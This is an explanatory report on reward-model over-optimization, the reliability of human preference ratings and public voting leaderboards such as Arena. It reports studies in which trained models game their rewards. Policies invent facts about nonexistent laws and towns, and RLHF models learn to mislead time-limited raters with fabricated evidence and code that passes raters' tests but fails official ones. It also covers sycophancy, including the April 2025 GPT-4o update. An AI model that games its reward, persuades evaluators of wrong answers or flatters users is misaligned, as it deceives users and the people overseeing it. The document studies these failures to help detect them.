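For best-of-*n* with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β) = 1.25.

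| Answers per prompt (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. A developer who generates a few dozen answers per prompt would run little risk with this reward model.

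For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log *d* = α/β − 1, and its height is β*d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, that gives *d* ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and a gain of about 1.8. (The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.)

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, then ran *n* = 60,000 and found that it still fit. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning curve by comparing several candidates, so there is less evidence for its exact form.

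Comparing best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence is a mistake, because reinforcement learning uses much more divergence for the same improvement. Best-of-*n* searches close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step. At equal proxy reward the two methods look more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

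### Why gold reward falls

Ordinary noise explains part of the shortfall, but not the fall. If a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve, then picking high scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The share of each extra proxy point that is real equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

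If the variance of the reward score's error is a third of the variance in answer quality, 75% of the gain in score reflects a gain in quality. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, however hard one optimizes.

Gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors behave differently at the extremes. Gao and colleagues suspect that this happens when the policy leaves the range of answers the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even when answers become longer than readers want. Gao and colleagues associate noise with α and this second failure with β.

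### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and reached higher peak gold scores. In the best-of-*n* example, halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak score to 2.5 and moves the peak to 25 nats, much farther than any practical *n* can reach. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so results from small reward models could predict the peak for a larger one.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. The two coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward-model size.

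Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The larger policy started out better but gained less.

The usual defense is a penalty on KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy settled at a smaller divergence, but its gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

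Another defense is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model during optimization. If the coefficients stay the same and each of *k* rounds covers an equal part of the distance *d*, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. These assumptions are optimistic, but later experiments by Wolf and colleagues (2025) found that repeated rounds reduce over-optimization, with diminishing gains.

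### Later results, including current reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts stood in for gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve fit the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the logarithm in the first curve may have little significance.

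The role of data is clearer now. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimization as picking the best of many random draws using imperfect information. They prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality, *K* the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how selective the policy can be. The second limits how many answers the data says anything about. Once *K* passes the second term, moving further from the starting model can't raise the ceiling.

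Aouad and colleagues tested how reward depends on the amount of data, *M*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and real prompts from Arena. As *M* went from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fit almost as well, while *M* and its square root fit badly. Under either logarithmic fit, reward grows very slowly with data; the square root of log *M* rises by only about 40% over that range. The theory also suggests that doubling the data justifies about 0.69 nats more divergence, which for best-of-*n* means doubling *n*. The experiments used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet confirmed this rule in an actual training run.

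With current reward models and a KL penalty, gold reward can level off instead of collapsing. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where they trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small proxies and used the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models as gold reward. Gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The proxy score kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of its gain had no matching gain in gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. This fits the early-stopping result from 2022, when most runs had no penalty.

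A plateau in average gold reward can hide serious faults, and so can a reward model's accuracy score. Two of the proxies had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%, but one rewarded confident detail and the other rewarded signs of diligence. Policies trained with the first proxy invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in response to 97–100% of test questions, compared with 83–95% before training. Policies trained with the second mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead.

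Proxy reward models trained on more data were harder to exploit. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, 42% of the gain was unsupported for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000.

A stronger judge's score can fall sharply while the training judge's score keeps rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they also graded the policy on a separate medical test with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Harsher grading would explain lower scores throughout, but not why one judge's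 score fell as the other's rose. The stronger judge may, however, have become less reliable as the policy's style changed.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the run without it had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping that run near its peak would have helped more than the remedy.

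In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, training too long also reversed the ranking of two creative-writing policies. The policy trained with a specially trained judge had the higher peak score, but it fell from 803 to 501. By the end, the policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge scored higher, at 542.

### Arena's AutoEval

Reward models now also score finished models on a public leaderboard. On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional leaderboard score before enough people have voted on it. Its reward model was trained on millions of pairwise votes from the site. Arena reports that the model's accuracy at predicting votes on text answers is 8–10% higher than that of LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some advantage is unsurprising, since Arena's model was trained on this audience's choices and the LLM judges are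 general-purpose models.

To score a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. Arena then combines these votes with human votes on other models and computes ratings in the usual way, in under an hour.

Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring every model released afterward. The rank correlation between these scores and the later live scores was above 0.98. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the model with the higher live score over 90% of the time when the live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. A 10-point lead is small, since on the standard rating scale it means winning only about 51.4% of votes.

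The scorer can compare models well even though individual votes are hard to predict, because it averages over many prompts, and a mistake that favors a model on one prompt can cancel against a mistake on another. This works only if the mistakes don't consistently favor the same model. When a policy is trained against the scorer, they do, because the policy learns to produce whatever the scorer wrongly rewards and repeats it across prompts.

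The 0.98 correlation is therefore weak evidence about models that developers have trained against AutoEval. Arena's test probably included no such models, because the scores weren't public until July. The results from 2022 and 2026 suggest that if a developer trained a model directly on AutoEval's scores, its AutoEval rating would rise faster than its rating from people, and the correlation would weaken for that developer's models.

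Training against a similar scorer is more realistic. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the company publishes part of its data and shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models on the site. A developer could use the published votes to build an imitation of AutoEval and train against it. If voters themselves like a bad habit, such as bluffing, both AutoEval and the live ranking will reward it, so the two will still correlate even though the answers are worse. If the imitation has a flaw that AutoEval lacks, exploiting it won't raise the AutoEval score and may lower it, as happened to gold reward in the original experiments. AutoEval scores would be inflated relative to the live ranking only by flaws that both scorers have and voters don't. Wang and colleagues' proxies learned quite different flaws from the same data, so such overlap may be limited,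 but nobody seems to have measured it for AutoEval.

Arena eventually updates the provisional score with human votes. This is a good safeguard, but it protects the public ranking better than private decisions. Arena also recommends AutoEval for shortlisting models before live testing, so a version that the scorer wrongly rejects may never get any human votes. A direct test would be to train a model against a scorer built from the published votes, then check whether its AutoEval score exceeds its live score by more than other models' scores do.

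### Practical rules for developers

The most useful precaution is to keep one evaluator out of training. It should preferably come from a different model family than the policy, because Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. The evaluator only has to run occasionally, so it can be more expensive than the one used in training. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as their training judge.

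A held-out evaluator stops being independent once a developer adds its scores to the reward. Wang and colleagues let the gold models check a random sample of answers during training. These checks improved the policy, but the researchers needed separate Gemma judges to establish that. Adding a second reward model to the training target also doesn't replace a held-out one. The judges rated policies trained on the lower of two proxies' scores worse than policies trained on one proxy's score.

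Developers should also record KL divergence at every checkpoint and plot both scores against it. A sensible place to stop is where the held-out score levels off, since no one number of nats is safe for all reward models. A trial with a small policy may indicate where that point lies for a larger one. The two peaks matched closely in the 2022 experiments, but those compared only two policy sizes.

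People still need to read some of the answers, because a held-out reward model can miss the same errors as the one used in training. Ordinary prompts may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues caught the invented laws and novels only by asking about things that don't exist. Raters need some prompts of this kind and time to check facts. They also need answers from before and after the held-out score leveled off, without labels showing which checkpoint produced each one.

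## How far can human preference judgments be trusted?

Most of the experiments in the previous section used a large reward model in place of human raters. That makes sense only if human judgments are a good standard. They are a good standard for matters of taste and large differences in quality, but they are much less reliable on whether a confident or agreeable answer is true, especially when the rater has a few minutes and no special knowledge.

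### What a rater sees and does

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern preference-rating task. A rater reads a conversation of up to 2,000 words, then two replies from different models, averaging about 1,700 characters each. The rater picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marks neither as valid, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. Raters may search the web but may not ask a language model. Three to five people judge each pair.

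*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a loosely structured task in which Anthropic's early raters wrote the user's side of a conversation and chose which of two replies to continue with. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful", but selected them for the quality of their conversations rather than the accuracy of their choices.

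Human preference judgments can mislead in three ways. Suppose raters compare a warm and a blunt reply to someone nervous about giving a presentation. A rater who sees little difference between them may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which is random disagreement. If the warm reply confidently cites an invented study about stage fright, most raters may believe it, which is systematic error. Preferences may also differ, with one presenter wanting comfort and another a checklist. Adding raters averages out random disagreement but does not correct systematic error, and where preferences differ, the combined result reflects only what the majority prefers.

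### How often raters agree

Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, and that researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an earlier project in which people chose among four answers, so guessing would give 25% agreement. Researchers on that project agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their labelers only 38% or 46% of the time.

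Agreement between human judges falls as the answers become more alike. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest summary comparisons, but only about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Reward-model accuracy matters most on these on-policy pairs.

Many datasets report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

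For a two-way choice, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. On graded scales, researchers use a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890, which looks like a large improvement.

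Much of the difference may come from filtering. *HelpSteer3* kept the three closest judgments of each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. With five raters and a two-way choice, this rule would produce perfect agreement even if the raters chose at random, because at least three would always match. The effect is milder on a six-point scale, and strict recruitment probably also raised agreement. Still, 0.890 measures agreement among the judgments that were kept, not how often specialists agree. When the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024) removed untrusted raters and kept the three closest ratings, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

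The same person can also give inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which one person had rated the same thing more than once. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a similar request in different words. Across prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. However, scores on a 100-point scale are harder to repeat than a choice between two visible answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many pairwise choices rest on stable preferences.

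They also argue that the inconsistency doesn't average out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this could be an artifact, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They say it is an open question whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

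### The ceiling on reward-model accuracy

If raters disagree, no reward model can match all of their choices. Suppose a share *q* of raters would pick the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters drawn at random then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The best possible reward model always names the more popular answer, so it matches a random rater with probability *q*. If *q* is the same for every pair and *A* is the agreement rate, the ceiling on accuracy is

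$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

With 73% agreement, *q* is 0.84. At the other extreme, where raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling equals the agreement rate, *A*. Real datasets fall between these two extremes.

| Agreement between two raters | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
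| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% |

A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's data matched about 72% of the human choices. If the crowdworkers agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the researchers, that was close to the highest accuracy anyone could achieve.

Noise also shrinks the differences between reward models. With *q* at 0.84, a model that picks the more popular answer on 90% of pairs scores about 77%, and a model that picks it on 80% scores about 70%, so a real gap of 10 points appears as 7. Benchmarks such as RewardBench avoid this ceiling by using pairs with a planted error or a known answer, so a 90% score there isn't comparable to a 70% score on human votes.

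Combining the judgments of more raters raises the ceiling. In OpenAI's summary data, using the majority vote of three labelers instead of one labeler's judgment raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula would predict 78% if every pair were equally hard and researchers were as reliable as labelers. It would predict no gain if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The observed 77% is close to the first prediction, which suggests that the true ceiling was near the top of its range, although the data covered only pairs that enough people had labeled.

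### Disagreement that isn't error

It is often wrong to treat raters in the minority as mistaken. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, after setting aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, raters on both sides considered their choice significantly better.

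The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. The most common causes were how much detail people wanted and, in HelpSteer2, how they liked it organized. In about a fifth of cases, the prompt was ambiguous. For instance, when asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one model introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Factual and other errors contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These shares are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately with one another on the causes (a kappa of about 0.6).

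Standard reward models hide disagreement among raters. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, gave one answer an average 76% chance of winning. On pairs where raters clearly agreed on the better answer, the average was 84%. If 60% of nervous presenters want a warm reply, a policy trained on scores like these is likely to give one to the other 40% as well.

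Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores instead of a single number, which made them considerably better at distinguishing pairs of responses that annotators disagree about from pairs they agree about. A developer can then have the model ask what the user wants in contested cases, or leave those pairs out of a test, though this method doesn't show which answer to give.

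### Confident answers hide errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They used hidden instructions to tell five language models to answer authoritatively, cautiously or in other styles. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 of the answers, and the researchers checked 300 themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers |
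|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew more assertive, the error rate found by the researchers doubled, while the rate marked by crowdworkers fell by more than two thirds. The researchers' figures are rough because each is based on around 60 answers and the checkers knew the purpose of the experiment. Cautious answers were also shorter and contained fewer claims to get wrong. But none of this explains why crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most.

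The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent under three minutes on each pair, too little time to check much.

Crowdworkers' general impressions of an answer also affected how they judged its specific qualities. When Hosking and colleagues swapped in an answer to a different prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual even though its facts hadn't changed. Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, so a policy trained on such ratings could learn to sound surer than it should. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this in Llama 2 13B, which people rated as more assertive than other models of equal quality, but the models differed in too many ways to attribute this to RLHF.

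### Do raters favor agreement?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then checked which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

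"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used prompts about 266 common misconceptions to compare answers that endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Five human raters judged each pair and also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

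This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the most convincing of 4,096, and raters couldn't look anything up. It also tested persuasion more than flattery, since the raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's grades matched those of human graders about 92% of the time. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built by Meta and described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Community Alignment has over 233,000 choices by 3,603 paid raters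 in five countries.

Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters still favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The three sources differed in prompts, models and raters, so it's hard to tell which of these explains the difference.

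Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta conclude that human preference data is too mixed to support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. That seems right for the data they examined, but they didn't train policies on it, and the over-optimization experiments suggest that training can turn a slight bias in the reward into a strong habit. The Meta team also tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without further training, which points to another cause.

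People rating answers about their own lives may be the least able to penalize flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on personal conflicts in which sycophantic answers raised people's ratings of response quality by 0.375 points and their wish to use the model again by 0.506. The same answers made them surer that they were in the right and reduced their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.530 points. A thumbs-up reflects the higher perceived quality and the wish to return, but not the reduced willingness to make amends.

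### When training exploits the rater

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes human raters' errors worse. They had people judge a model's answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether each answer came from before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, given the model's choice and its argument. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both tasks have answer keys, so the researchers could compare the participants' judgments with the correct answers.

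| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on untimed human ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Raters made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540). After RLHF, the reading model was better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for one answer, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests. One of its programs passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The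 program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed a rater's first test.

When Wen and colleagues trained on the answer key instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The model therefore seems to have learned to persuade from the imperfect reward.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the three-minute limit forced raters to rely on the model's argument. For programming, the researchers built a reward that imitates how their raters check code instead of using human ratings. There were only 10 programming raters, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The models had 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would get more of these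 questions right, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update that month to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, showed what can happen when a company relies on users' approval. OpenAI began rolling it out on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through testing.

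Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release test for it. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the experts' vague complaint.

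The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is plausible and fits the experiments above, but the company published no measurements separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI added in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

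The A/B test was probably accurate about what it measured. Users may well have liked the new answers in the short run, and a larger sample would have given the same result with more confidence. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests, planning an optional early-access phase for some releases, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

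### How well the remedies work

Human preference is still the right target for much of what chatbots do. If someone wants a poem about a goldfish, there is no better test than whether readers like it. People also notice gross failures. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, raters scored an answer to the wrong prompt below its rival more than 97% of the time. The remedies matter most when an answer is wrong in a way the rater can't easily see.

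Good evidence shows that collecting more votes per pair reduces noise, but it also makes mistakes that most raters share more frequent. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of approving a wrong answer, as in the reading task after RLHF, a majority of three will approve it 78% of the time.

Better instructions and training raise agreement. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, raised agreement between raters and researchers from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months by using clearer criteria, a strict entrance test and a two-stage process. OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement on summaries after discussing them. High agreement shows that people have learned to apply the same standard, which is useful only if the standard is good.

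There is less evidence that instructions remove bias. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were instructed to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned anything akin to sycophancy. But justifications can miss bias, because a rater who trusts an answer for its confidence will say that it was correct. Anthropic also told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and their choices still favored answers that matched the user's beliefs.

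Public evidence that experts judge answers better than non-experts is thin, though they ought to catch more errors, particularly in fields like medicine or programming. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house experts with members of the public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the rest, one group called a tie. All the answers came from one model, so there may have been few large differences between them. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3's specialist labels led two benchmarks when they came out, but nobody had generalists label the same pairs for comparison.

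Giving evaluators more time almost certainly helps, since the answer key for the reading task came from people who had no time limit. It's unclear how much time is enough, because Wen and colleagues tested only one limit per task. Crowdworkers with a search engine still missed most of the factual errors, so access to one isn't enough by itself. Paying evaluators for each claim they check might work better than paying for each pair they finish. Language models can also help by criticizing an answer or writing tests for a program, though Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such assistance hasn't tried it on subtle, misleading errors.

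Developers can at least measure the problem with little extra effort by mixing answers with known errors into ordinary rating work and recording how often raters approve them. The errors should come from the model being tested because training can remove the mistakes that raters usually catch and leave the others, as in the programming task. If raters prefer a new version more often and also approve its wrong answers more often, part of its higher win rate comes from persuasion.

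## What does a rank on a public voting leaderboard show?

Arena's voters are volunteers who bring their own questions, unlike most of the raters in the previous section, who were paid and followed written instructions. Their votes produce one of the most widely cited rankings of chat models. A high rank is good evidence that these visitors tend to like a model's answers, but much weaker evidence that the model beats others ranked close to it. The rank also partly reflects how many versions the developer tried on the site before releasing one.

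### From a vote to a rank

Visitors to Arena write a prompt, compare the responses of two unnamed models, and can keep chatting with both until one seems better. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, requires at least one of the two models to be publicly available.

Arena discards some votes. LMSYS used keywords to filter out conversations that name a model or company, since a voter who knows which answer is ChatGPT's is no longer voting blind. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has since September 2025 also removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

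A Bradley–Terry regression computes the ratings from the remaining votes. Because the site shows some pairs more often than others, the regression weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would pick that pair. If A meets B three times as often as it meets C, each vote on A against C counts three times as much as a vote on A against B. Without this weighting, a model that did badly against an opponent it met often would lose too many points.

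The regression also gives each rating a confidence interval, which narrows as votes accumulate. LMSYS proposed to rank models by comparing these intervals:

$$\text{rank}(m) = 1 + \text{number of models whose lower limit is above } m\text{'s upper limit}$$

LMArena published ratings and 95% intervals for the top ten models in a set of votes released in July 2025. Applying the formula to them gives these ranks for seven of the ten:

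| Model | Rating | Interval | Place by rating | Rank by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 3 | 2 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1078 | 1071–1085 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067 | 1059–1075 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055–1067 | 10 | 6 |

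A model ranked second has only one model clearly ahead of it, and five of the ten models share that rank. Llama 4 Maverick is ninth by rating but fourth by rank, because only three models are clearly ahead of it. The formula is designed so that, with high probability, no model gets a rank worse than its true rank, but a model can easily get a better one. Strictly, this guarantee needs somewhat wider intervals than the ones in the table.

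### Who votes, and on what

LMSYS expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. It sorted their early prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of them. The prompts were varied, but LMSYS acknowledged that they might not match how people use models in their work.

The gap between two models can depend heavily on the topic of the prompts. LMSYS took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on movie recommendations. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. The samples were small, but a model's rating could clearly change because visitors began asking about different topics, even if the model stayed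 the same.

Arena offers separate leaderboards for many kinds of prompts. One of them, Arena Expert, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specialized reasoning. A developer choosing a model for legal work should look at the legal leaderboard before the overall one, though it has fewer votes and therefore wider confidence intervals.

LMSYS also checked the quality of the votes. Berkeley graduate students rejudged a sample of battles without seeing the models' names, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of battles and with one another in 79% to 90%. LMSYS attributed most of the additional disagreement with voters to voters' mistakes and the factual errors they overlooked, which fits the evidence in the previous section. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81% of battles, while the two students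 preferred it in 87% and 89%, so the voters' errors made the better model's lead look smaller but didn't change the order.

An individual's experience can also differ from the average. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that he had become "a bit suspicious" of the leaderboard, as The Decoder reported. A Gemini model that had ranked far ahead of the rest disappointed him, while Claude 3.5, which he found to be among the best, ranked much lower. He may have wanted different things from a chatbot than most visitors did, so his experience doesn't show that the votes were wrong.

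### What the ratings assume

The ratings are sound only if the recorded votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs. Changes to the site can bias the votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it started counting those votes. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias to separate the effects of position and company from the models' ratings.

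The formula also assumes transitivity (if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C), which can fail when models are good at different things. Changes in Arena's mix of prompts can therefore distort the ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

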